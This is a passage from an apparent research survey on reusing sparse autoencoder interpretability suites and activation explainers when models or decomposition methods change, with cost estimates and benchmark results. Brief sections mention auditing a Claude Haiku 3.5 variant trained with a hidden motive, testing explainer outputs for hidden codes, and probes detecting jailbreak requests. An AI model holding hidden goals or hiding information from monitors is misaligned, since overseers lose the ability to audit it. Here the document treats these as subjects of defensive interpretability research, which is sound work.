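Scoring feature descriptions costs far more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses the pipeline on 540 latents from SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. The descriptions cost about $5 and the scores about $45. At those prices, a dictionary of 131,072 latents would cost about $1,200 to describe and $10,900 to score.

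Many existing labels may not be worth keeping. *SAEVerbalizer* reports a manual check of 200 random latents from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with 262K latents, trained on layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the latent most strongly had no clear pattern. Of the other 45 latents, 23 had accurate labels, so only 11.5 percent of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. This is much worse than GPT-4o's ratings of Llama Scope suggested, but those dictionaries were narrower.

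### When an old label still applies

Researchers can reuse a latent's label in a warm-started or translated SAE, or in a shared dictionary like the one that Ognev and colleagues extend to new models, because the latent keeps its index. In an SAE trained from scratch, they can reuse labels only for latents that have a match in the old dictionary.

A latent with the same number can respond to somewhat different text in different models. Kim and colleagues compared the inputs that most activate each latent of their shared SAE in different models. The median overlap across 590 candidate latents was 0.57, so two lists of equal length would share about 73 percent of their entries. A label based on one model's list could therefore miss some of what activates the latent in another.

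Labels can also fail on new text when the model stays the same. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Latents whose labels describe a meaning missed that meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as within English. They missed it more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, although a fixed rule converts one into the other. If a laboratory scores its labels on English web text and later rescores them on a new model with multilingual conversations, the change of text alone could lower the scores. Scoring the labels on the old model with the same conversations would show how much of the drop comes from the change of model.

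Rescoring every label saves little money. At the prices above, scoring an old label costs 0.9 times as much as writing and scoring a new one. If a share f of the old labels fail and the laboratory replaces them, the total cost relative to starting again is

$$0.9 + f$$

Starting again is cheaper once more than 10 percent of the labels fail. Reuse saves much more if the laboratory rescores only a sample. For about $83, it could score 1,000 random labels and estimate the failure rate to within about 3 percentage points. The sample wouldn't show which of the remaining labels are wrong, so the laboratory should still rescore every label it relies on for safety work.

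### Training a model to describe activations

Another approach is to describe a whole activation in words, without an SAE. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor R reads only the description and predicts the activation. Training minimises the average error:

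$$L = E\,\|h - R(z)\|^2 \qquad\qquad z \sim V(h)$$

The verbaliser and reconstructor together are called a natural-language autoencoder because they resemble an SAE with text in place of latents. Unmodified copies of the model write nonsense when given an activation, so the Anthropic team first fine-tuned both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The verbaliser then wrote several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning rewarded the descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation most accurately. The finished autoencoders explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

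The reconstruction error doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions carried information in a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the descriptions often make false claims about the text, and further training didn't make these less common. Claims about a passage's theme are more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

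These explainers take a lot of compute to train and run, and each covers only one layer of one model. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs (576 GPU-hours), not counting the initial fine-tuning, and raised explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so the team considers it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

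Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they didn't study it carefully. For a successor trained from scratch, a lab would need a new explainer or a map into the old model's coordinates. Kim and colleagues used such a map to connect an existing explainer to several other models.

### Using one model's explainer on another

*SAEVerbalizer* describes latents directly from their writing directions, so a trained explainer needs no example passages. It adds a latent's direction v to the activations h of the last four tokens in a fixed prompt, at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B:

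$$h' = h + 0.2\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here n̄ is the average length of those four activations. The researchers fine-tuned the later layers on 48,000 labelled latents, and these layers then generate a description. A judge model compares this description with the latent's label on Neuronpedia and also accepts descriptions somewhat broader or narrower than the label.

On 1,000 latents with especially good labels, the explainer's output matched the label 56 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the model before fine-tuning. Without further training, the explainer reached 66 percent on a similar test set from another SAE on the same layer. A laboratory that replaces an SAE but keeps the model could therefore reuse the explainer.

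The table shows how often this explainer agreed with the labels of latents mapped in from the smaller Gemma 3 models, compared with explainers trained on those models.

| Latents from | Explainer | Good labels (1,000 latents) | Best labels, low-numbered latents (200) | Best labels, whole dictionary (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Its own | 17.6% | 35.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27B, through a map | 18.2% | 39.0% | 17.4% |
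| Gemma 3 4B | Its own | 37.6% | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B, through a map | 32.8% | 49.0% | 32.1% |

The gains for the 1B model are small. The largest, 3.5 percentage points, is 7 latents out of 200, and the researchers also used those 200 latents to choose which version of the map to keep. The losses for the 4B model are larger, at 5 to 7 points. Each result comes from a single training run. In both cases a large model describes a smaller one's latents, whereas a laboratory with a new, larger model would need a smaller model to describe a larger one's. The test latents also all had good labels, but the explainer will write a description for any other latent, even one with no clear meaning.

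*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes whole activations and works across model families. An adapter converts an activation into a series of vectors that Qwen3-4B can process as it does words. The researchers first trained the adapter so that Qwen could reproduce the original text. They then trained the adapter and a LoRA for Qwen together on 950,000 questions and answers about short texts. To reuse the explainer, they froze Qwen and its LoRA and trained only a new adapter for the next model.

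Reusing the LoRA and training only a new adapter worked nearly as well as training both. On Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the similarity between the explainer's answers and the reference answers was 0.346 with a LoRA learned from Qwen's activations, compared with 0.369 for one learned from Llama's. On Qwen's activations, reusing the LoRA learned from Llama's made almost no difference (0.347 against 0.344). But the adapter contains about two thirds of the trained weights, and every layer of every model needs its own. The paper also reports a fall from 33.6 to 14.3 GPU-hours per pass through the training data, but this came from reading a 12B model's activations with a 4B model instead of another 12B one, not from freezing the LoRA.

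A small experiment in 2026 used an explainer from one model family to describe SAE latents from another. Neuronpedia's team had noticed that Anthropic's verbalisers can describe an SAE's decoder directions, though they were trained on whole activations. The experimenter fitted a linear map from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B to layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B on 800 sentences, tested it on another 200, then used it to map 45 Qwen latents into Gemma and had Gemma's verbaliser describe them.

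On average, these descriptions had a cosine similarity 0.16 higher with the Qwen verbaliser's description of the same latent than with its descriptions of the other latents. Mixing each direction with an average Gemma activation raised this difference to 0.21. The difference would be about zero if the verbaliser's output didn't depend on its input, so some of the meaning carried over. But the latents covered clear topics such as war, music and cooking, and the descriptions were compared with another model's descriptions, not with the text that activates each latent. One latent for food and recipes was described as being about mushrooms, and a reader without the original label would have had no reason to doubt that description.

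### Whether the description comes from the activation

An explainer is a language model, so it can answer partly from what it learned in its own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how often this happens. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about a short text, such as which currency a country uses, without giving it any activations. It got 64 percent right, the same as a trained explainer that read the activations. An explainer can pass this kind of test by recovering the words of the text and answering from its own knowledge, so the test gives little evidence about what the model being explained knows.

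They then fine-tuned the model under study on biographies of invented people. An explainer that had never seen the biographies got every question about them wrong. This may be partly because the activations carried little of the information, since a linear probe in a related test was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time, with at most 10 possible answers per attribute. The reverse test is more convincing. When the explainer had learned the invented facts and the model under study had not, the explainer still gave them as answers 12 to 45 percent of the time.

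This is a serious problem for reuse, since a newer model has probably learned things that an older explainer hasn't. In Anthropic's auditing test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided it by building their explainer, a natural-language autoencoder, from the audited model's own weights. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, which it had learned partly from documents about an invented study, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. The autoencoder helped an auditing agent find the motive without access to those documents, but an explainer built from an older model wouldn't have had that knowledge.

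Accuracy can fall further when the explainer and the model it explains come from different families. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral explainer on Llama's activations, it answered between 0 and 20 percent of questions correctly, depending on the type of question, compared with 41 to 84 percent for a Llama explainer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports much smaller losses between families, perhaps because its adapter learns to align the two models before it is trained on any questions.

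In that paper's controls, the fine-tuned Qwen still did fairly well on classification questions without the adapter, which suggests that it had learned to guess typical answers. It did much worse on facts and summaries, where it needed the activation. Random adapter outputs didn't help the original Qwen. Even with a trained adapter, the details were often wrong. Two judge models found the topic at least partly right in 64 to 70 percent of answers about facts, but the details in only 24 to 30 percent. For example, one answer described a news item about Syria moving its security forces within Lebanon as being about Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp.

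A laboratory that borrows an explainer can run a similar check by giving it the wrong latent's direction and seeing whether the description changes. The laboratory can also score each description as it would an old label, by testing whether the description predicts which passages activate the latent in the new model. This scoring takes most of the compute that ordinary labelling does, because the explainer replaces only the step of writing the description, which uses less compute.

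## What happens when the decomposition method is replaced

A suite can also lose value while its model is still in use, because someone finds a better way to decompose activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Unlike a new model, which can stop an old SAE from working, a new design leaves it usable, so the laboratory only has to decide whether the improvement is worth the cost of rebuilding.

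### From an L1 penalty to direct control of sparsity

The first SAEs for language models used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. They got their sparsity from an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latent values:

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

This penalty makes latents' values too small. Suppose a latent with a direction of length one represents a concept of strength a. Training minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives the latent a value of f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the value is 0.9, so the reconstruction is 10 percent too weak even though the direction is right. Raising λ to make the SAE sparser increases this error.

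Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty and kept only the K largest values:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x-b)\big) \qquad\qquad L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2$$

Researchers tested for shrinkage by holding the set of active latents fixed and solving for the strengths that gave the lowest error. The strengths rose on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK ones. Using the corrected strengths closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so shrinkage wasn't the only problem with ReLU SAEs. TopK latents were also easier to describe. Simple word patterns predicted more than 1.5 times as large a share of their activations as they did for ReLU latents, with slightly lower precision.

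Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using exactly K latents on every token is probably not ideal, since some tokens carry more information than others. JumpReLU allows the number to vary by giving each latent its own threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents:

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i H(z_i-\theta_i)$$

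Here z_i is the latent's value before the threshold θ_i is applied, and H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. H is flat on both sides of its step, so ordinary training has no gradient for adjusting θ_i. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate one from tokens where z_i is close to θ_i.

On three layers of Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations as well as TopK ones or slightly better, and people found the latents about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a "mild improvement". On Gemma 2 2B, *SAEBench* found that with fewer than 100 active latents, TopK preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU, and ReLU did worst. Between 100 and 500, most designs were about equal. A laboratory with a TopK suite, such as Llama Scope, would have little reason to rebuild it with JumpReLU.

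A lab with a suite of ReLU SAEs can get some of the improvement without further training. Gao and colleagues replaced the activation function in trained SAEs. Sometimes an SAE trained with a low L1 penalty and then switched to TopK or JumpReLU did better than one trained with a higher penalty to reach the same sparsity. The latents keep their directions and index numbers, and their labels probably stay accurate because the switch mainly removes weak activations.

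### Matryoshka training

Sparsity causes another fault, called absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for female names and another for the name "Lily". Both should fire on "Lily". But if the "Lily" latent's decoder direction also includes the female-name direction, the general latent can stay inactive, and the SAE gets the same reconstruction with one active latent instead of two. Someone using the general latent to find female names would then miss "Lily".

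Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found exactly this case in a small model trained on children's stories. Their solution, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts the latents in order and requires the first m of them to reconstruct the activation alone, for several values of m:

$$L = \sum_{m\in M}\|x-\hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2 + \alpha L_{dead}$$

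The experiments on Gemma 2 2B built each reconstruction from the first m latents, using five values of m from 2,048 to 65,536. Suppose the first 2,048 latents include one for female names but none for "Lily". If the female-name latent doesn't fire on "Lily", the smallest reconstruction gets worse, so training encourages that latent to fire.

Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption using latents for a word's first letter, where the right answer is known. With 40 active latents, their Matryoshka sparse autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It explained slightly less variance (70 percent against 72) and took about 50 percent longer to train.

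In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures at typical sparsities, and widening the dictionary made absorption clearly worse in every other design. These results aren't fully independent confirmation, because the two papers share authors and SAEs. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on a test that deletes a few latents to remove an unwanted association, such as gender, from a classifier for professions.

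Matryoshka training could also reduce the work of labeling. Separate SAEs at the five sizes would have 118,784 latents in total, while the nested SAE has 65,536, and each latent keeps the same index at every size that includes it. A laboratory that wants all five sizes would therefore have about 45 percent fewer labels to write.

### From states to computations

Even an ideal SAE doesn't describe how an MLP turns one representation into another. Suppose an MLP neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the strengths of two SAE latents. If both are 1, the output is 1, and removing either latent reduces it to 0. If one is 1 and the other is 0, the output is already 0, so removing the active latent changes nothing. Each latent's effect on the output depends on the other latent, so no fixed number describes it.

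A transcoder can have a single latent for "a and b together", whose contribution to the output is its strength times a fixed direction. The version in Gemma Scope 2 also has a direct linear path from the MLP's input x:

$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x)-\hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\cdot\text{sparsity penalty} \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}f(x)+b_{dec}+W_{skip}\,x$$

The last term handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the latents only have to represent the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that adding it lowered FVU at the same L0 in both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders address a separate problem, the repetition of one concept in many layers, so they give smaller circuit maps.

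An old residual-stream SAE remains useful alongside transcoders because it decomposes the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder approximates the computation of an MLP layer. A laboratory can reuse little of an old SAE in a transcoder, though. If the SAE was trained on the MLP's output, the laboratory could try copying its decoder directions, since a transcoder writes to the same space. It would still have to learn the encoder directions from scratch, because a transcoder reads the MLP's input.

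### Whether SAEs help with practical tasks

Most of these comparisons test how well an SAE decomposes activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with training probes, which people already do with other methods. They collected 113 binary classification datasets and worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, then fitted a logistic regression to those latents.

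Because a practitioner can choose which datasets to use a new method on, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, once from five ordinary methods and once from those five plus SAE probes, and compared the two choices on test data. When data was plentiful and balanced, they chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score.

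They expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a dictionary of ready-made concepts might prevent a probe from learning noise. They tried as few as 2 training examples, classes as unbalanced as 5 to 95, and training sets with up to half the labels wrong. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets with altered test examples, ordinary logistic regression usually generalised better than SAE probes. One latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase.

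The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. SAE probes that used each latent's maximum over the whole text beat the last-token baselines on 19.6 percent of datasets, compared with 2.2 percent for SAE probes that used only the last token. The figure fell from 19.6 to 8.7 percent when the baselines included an ordinary probe that also used every token.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the eight designs on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to practical usefulness. These findings are an argument against rebuilding an old suite if a laboratory uses its SAEs mainly for probing. The argument is weaker if the laboratory relies on individual labels, since absorption can make them misleading.

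### Google DeepMind's change of priority

In an earlier update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs and studying their basic science as its two main goals. In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were eventually going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception.

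They tested whether probes could detect harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules). They also included requests that look harmful but aren't, such as one to put a dangerous passage into capital letters. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the test set. Probes on single SAE latents did much worse. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data but generalised less well than the linear probe.

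Part of the problem was that the SAEs discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar kinds of examples than one trained on the original activation, but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones.

Continuing to train the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and SAEs trained from scratch on conversations did no better. This is evidence for warm starts, though it covers only one task and the measurements were noisy.

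Smith and colleagues changed direction because other groups had reported similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and clear successes against good baselines were rare. They didn't consider their own result decisive. They speculate that the field has put too much effort into SAEs, but still expect them to be useful in some situations.

Smith and colleagues used an SAE to find a flaw in their own data. A latent for question marks separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training any probes, so the SAEs contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They showed that an ordinary probe could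 also reveal the flaw, by running the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what it responded to.

An old SAE suite can still be useful for checking datasets after its model has been replaced. Smith and colleagues point out that someone can run a dataset through Gemma 2 and its SAEs to look for flaws, then use the cleaned dataset on a larger model that has no SAEs. The latents only have to describe the text, so it doesn't matter that the two models have different coordinates.

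When Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, it repeated that fundamental SAE research had a lower priority and said it hoped the suite would be useful to the community. McDougall and colleagues give a more specific reason for the release, a surge of work that uses SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour. They want to see SAEs used for large-scale circuit analysis and for debugging strange behaviour, and are less interested in new designs.

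Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, also defend SAEs mainly as tools for discovery. They accept that probes often match or beat SAEs when labelled data is available, but argue that the clearest advantage of SAEs is finding structure without labels. Jiralerspong and Bricken's latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text is a good example, because nobody had known to look for it. But examples like this don't show how often a method that takes fewer resources would have found the same thing, or how many useless latents someone had to read first.

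### Methods without a dictionary of activations

Some newer methods don't produce a dictionary at all. Natural-language autoencoders describe activations in words, and two other approaches take apart the model's weights.

Parameter decomposition, which researchers began to develop in 2025, splits a weight matrix into simple components that add up to the original:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each component reads from one direction, v_c, and writes to another, u_c. The components are trained so that, on any one input, removing all but a few barely changes the model's output. One component might help map countries to their capitals, while another helps put verbs into the past tense. The components have to add up to the model's own weights, whereas an SAE can learn directions that the model never uses.

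An SAE's weights can't serve as the components, because they don't add up to W. The old SAE could still help to explain them, as long as the model is the same. If d is the writing direction of a latent labelled "French" at the point where W reads, then

$$W d = \sum_c u_c\,(v_c^\top d)$$

The components with the largest values of v_cᵀd respond most strongly to that direction. Researchers could start with these components, but they would still have to test what each one does. The first demonstrations used very small models, so it is hard to predict from them how much work it would take to replace a full suite this way.

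The other approach changes the model itself. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers described transformers trained with nearly all their weights at zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so the circuit behind a simple behaviour can be small enough to read directly. But such a model needs far more compute to perform as well as an ordinary one.

A model trained this way from random weights has its own coordinates, so an old SAE's directions, thresholds and latent numbers are useless on it. The old prompts and explanations can still help. For example, if researchers inferred from an SAE circuit that a model closes a bracket by storing the type of the opening bracket, they can look for the same steps in the sparse model. But their findings may not hold for the ordinary model. The OpenAI team also reported early work on linking sparse models to existing ordinary ones, which might eventually let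 researchers compare the two more directly.

### What survives a change of method

Replacing the decomposition method does not affect probes and steering vectors built from raw activations, because they depend on the model and not on how its activations are decomposed. In an SAE suite, mostly the tests and the training inputs can be reused.

Stored activations can train any new design whose loss depends only on activations, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. They might also be enough to train transcoders. In Gemma, the residual stream after an MLP equals the stream before it plus the MLP's output. A laboratory that stored both the later stream and the output could subtract the output from the stream and normalise the result to get the MLP's input, provided that the tokens are in the same order in both files. But training an SAE to preserve the model's predictions requires running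 the model.

Keeping activations saves little compute for a large suite of SAEs, as the estimates for Gemma Scope showed. It saves more for a few narrow SAEs, but the laboratory has to pay to store them until a better method arrives. For example, Matryoshka SAEs came five months after JumpReLU SAEs.

Training code can largely be reused. McDougall and colleagues adapted the original Gemma Scope code for the second suite, and used the same shuffling method and the same way of dividing work between chips for single-layer tools. The software for running old SAEs may also need little change, because a trained BatchTopK SAE, including the Matryoshka version, uses one fixed threshold for all its latents and can therefore run as a JumpReLU SAE with equal thresholds.

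Evaluation sets can also be reused, but a laboratory should test the old and new SAEs again under the same conditions. *SAEBench* recommends comparing designs at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, because many scores depend heavily on sparsity. Its tests take one to two hours per SAE. Researchers can also check the new dictionary against known features. If a probe shows that the model represents harmful intent, they can check whether the dictionary has a latent for it and how often that latent fails to activate on a clear example.

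If the new SAE starts from random values, the old SAE's weights, latent indices and thresholds don't carry over to it. Labels carry over only to new latents that have a match in the old dictionary.

Matching latents is especially risky where the new method has fixed a fault. An old latent might fire on female names except "Lily", while its closest Matryoshka counterpart fires on all of them. A label that noted the exception would be wrong for the new latent, though the label "female names" would fit it better than it fit the old one.

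Copying weights can preserve more, as when developers start multi-layer tools from single-layer SAEs.

### Carrying selected latents into new SAEs

Martin-Linares and Ling tried to preserve only the most useful latents. They began with a Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and scored the latents in its smallest nested dictionary by their importance to the model's predictions. For latent j, the score is

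$$A_j = Q_{0.99}\left(\left|a_j\; g^\top \frac{d_j}{\|d_j\|}\right|\right)$$

Here a_j is the latent's strength on a token, d_j is its writing direction, and g measures how the prediction loss responds to small changes in the activation. Q₀.₉₉ is the 99th percentile over tokens, so a latent scores highly only if it has a strong effect on at least about 1 percent of them.

They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90 percent of the total score, copied those latents' detecting directions into a new SAE, and froze them. They reset everything else to random values, including the writing directions and all the biases. After training, they scored the copied latents together with the new SAE's smallest group and selected again. They trained seven SAEs this way, and the selections from the last two shared 197 latents.

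To test whether these directions were special, they trained one SAE with the 197 directions as frozen latents and another with the same number of random ones. The second SAE almost stopped using its frozen latents during training, while the first kept using them. New SAEs built around the 197 latents also did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several *SAEBench* tests, including absorption, but their interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values.

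Building SAEs around the same 197 latents doesn't save compute. Finding the latents took seven training runs, and each later SAE takes as much compute to train as an ordinary one. The benefit would be that researchers could keep studying the same latents at different sparsities. But the 197 latents are only 0.3 percent of the dictionary, and freezing a latent's detecting direction doesn't fix when the latent fires, because its bias can change. Martin-Linares and Ling didn't test whether old labels still applied. They also ran all their experiments on one layer of one model, so their results don't show whether the directions could be reused in a successor model.

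### New methods and new models by date

A better method than the one used in the first Gemma Scope appeared before Gemma 3 did. The suite used JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues published in July 2024, the month the suite was released. Bussmann and colleagues first described Matryoshka SAEs five months later, on December 19, and Gemma 3 followed in March 2025. Llama Scope, which used TopK SAEs, came out only two months before Matryoshka SAEs.

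Gemma Scope 2 used a form of Matryoshka training, but it came out exactly a year after the method was first described. This time the new model was a bigger problem than a new method. Gemma 4 followed about fifteen weeks later, before any new SAE design had clearly replaced Matryoshka. Martin-Linares and Ling's preprint is dated January 1, 2026, less than two weeks after Gemma Scope 2's release, but its improvements were mixed.

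A new decomposition method is also less disruptive to existing SAEs than a new model. After December 2024, researchers could still use Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 as before, and Kantamneni and colleagues did so in 2025. The same SAEs can't process activations from Gemma 3 1B, which have a different length. A lab can therefore often put off adopting a better method until it has to build a suite for a new model anyway, as Google DeepMind did with Matryoshka training.

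## How reuse changes the cost over a series of models

Suppose a laboratory builds a suite for one model and then needs equivalent tools for N successors. Count a complete new suite as one unit of cost, and let w be the cost of adapting the old suite to each successor, including any mapping, further training, relabelling and checking. The totals are

$$C_{\text{anew}} = N+1 \qquad\qquad C_{\text{reuse}} = 1+Nw$$

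so reuse saves a share N(1 − w)/(N + 1) of the cost. The share grows with each successor but never reaches 1 − w, because the laboratory pays for the first suite in full either way. With four successors, the totals are:

| Cost of adapting to each successor (w) | Total, in units | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training anew) | 5 | None |
| 0.7 | 3.8 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 40% |
| 1/160 | 1.03 | 80% |

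The values 0.5 and 0.7 come from Chen and colleagues, who saved 30 to 50 percent of the operations when they moved SAEs from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m, both tiny models. The value 1/160 comes from a single SAE for Mistral-7B and one chat model fine-tuned from it. None of these values is a forecast of the compute needed to adapt a suite of SAEs to a new frontier model.

Both figures also count only training compute. If relabelling and checking add 0.1 units per successor, the total for w = 1/160 rises from 1.03 to 1.43, and the range of 3.0 to 3.8 becomes 3.4 to 4.2. When adaptation takes very little compute, relabelling and checking make up nearly all of what each successor adds to the total.

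Reuse saves a larger share of the total cost when models grow. If each suite costs twice as much as the one before, building five new suites costs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units. Building the first and adapting it for the other four models at half the cost of a new suite takes 16 units. This saves 48 percent, compared with 40 percent if all five suites cost the same to build.

For small models, reuse may not save enough GPU time to justify the effort. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports that training an SAE for Gemma 2 2B takes 8.2 hours on one A100 GPU. At that rate, training one SAE for each of the 26 layers takes about 213 hours. Halving that time for each of four successors of the same size would save a total of about 18 days on one GPU. A researcher could easily spend longer than that getting a map between two models to work.

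### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every adaptation as equally good, but errors can build up if a laboratory adapts each suite from the previous one. If each transfer leaves 90 percent of the correct labels correct, about 66 percent are still correct after four transfers. Adapting every successor directly from the original suite avoids this buildup, but later models may differ more from the original, so each adaptation could become harder.

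A laboratory could instead train a new suite occasionally. If it does so for the first and fourth models and adapts suites for the other three at w = 0.5, the total is 3.5 units, half a unit more than if it adapted suites for all four successors. No suite is then more than two transfers from a newly trained one.

Missed features matter more in a safety audit than in most research. Let Δp be the extra chance that an adapted suite misses a dangerous feature that a new suite would have found, and let H be the harm from missing it, in the same units as the cost of a suite. Reuse is then worthwhile for a successor only if

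$$1-w > \Delta p \times H$$

With w = 0.5 and a harm H equal to 100 suites, the extra chance Δp has to be below half a percentage point. None of the experiments on reuse comes close to measuring Δp that precisely. For a laboratory studying how models handle grammar, H is close to zero, so the condition is easy to meet.

The most convincing way to test whether an adapted tool still works is to compare it with a newly trained one, but training a new suite for every successor would cancel the saving. A laboratory can instead compare only a sample of layers. Training new SAEs on 3 of 26 layers adds about 0.12 units per successor, which raises the total for w = 0.5 from 3.0 to about 3.5. The comparison would catch a general failure, but not a problem confined to the other 23 layers.

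### How long old suites stay in use

Researchers keep using SAE suites long after newer models appear. The original Gemma Scope dates from July 2024, and Google has since released two more generations of Gemma. Yet *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (November 2026) tests its method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B explicitly because both have public SAEs. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (November 2026) uses Gemma Scope as a baseline for five kinds of SAE newly trained on Gemma 2 2B.

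SAEs for GPT-2, a model from 2019, are also still in use. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses a GPT-2 SAE from 2024 alongside SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses SAEs that other groups had released for seven models, including GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and three sizes of Gemma 3.

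Some of these projects would have been hard without a suite. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) removes selected latents' contributions from the residual stream and needs 70 SAEs, one for every layer of a GPT-2, a Gemma and a Llama model. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) relies on both Gemma Scope latents and their automatic descriptions to study whether a model can report which of its own latents are active.

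Researchers can also study the suites themselves. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests the released weights of Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope for a flaw related to extremely large activations. The older suites are as useful as the newer ones for this purpose, since a flaw that appears in several suites is unlikely to be one team's mistake.

These papers show that old suites are still in use, but not how common this is. Some of the projects may have begun before newer suites were available. Neither Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2 nor the suite's Neuronpedia page gives download or visitor numbers, and hosting shows only that a suite is available. On the Neuronpedia page, McDougall and colleagues still send beginners to the demonstration of the original 2024 Gemma Scope, which they consider easier to start with. Courses may switch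 to newer suites sooner than researchers do. Google DeepMind expected ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, to replace the original suite with Gemma Scope 2 in its exercises.

An old model suits research on methods because it stays the same. Researchers can test a new SAE design against Gemma Scope on the same model, Gemma 2 2B, and the same text, and can also compare it with results from earlier papers. Researchers who train their own SAEs also choose old models. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tests a new design on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, although it trains its SAEs on only about 29 million tokens and a newer small model would have been affordable.

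Auditors need to know what a particular model represents and does, and Gemma Scope contains no information about Gemma 4's weights. A latent for deception in Gemma 2 can suggest what to look for in Gemma 4, but it can't show whether Gemma 4 has anything similar. Gemma Scope is still useful for auditing products that run on Gemma 2 or a version fine-tuned from it. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies base-model Gemma Scope SAEs to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and cites earlier tests to justify doing so.

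### How quickly models are replaced

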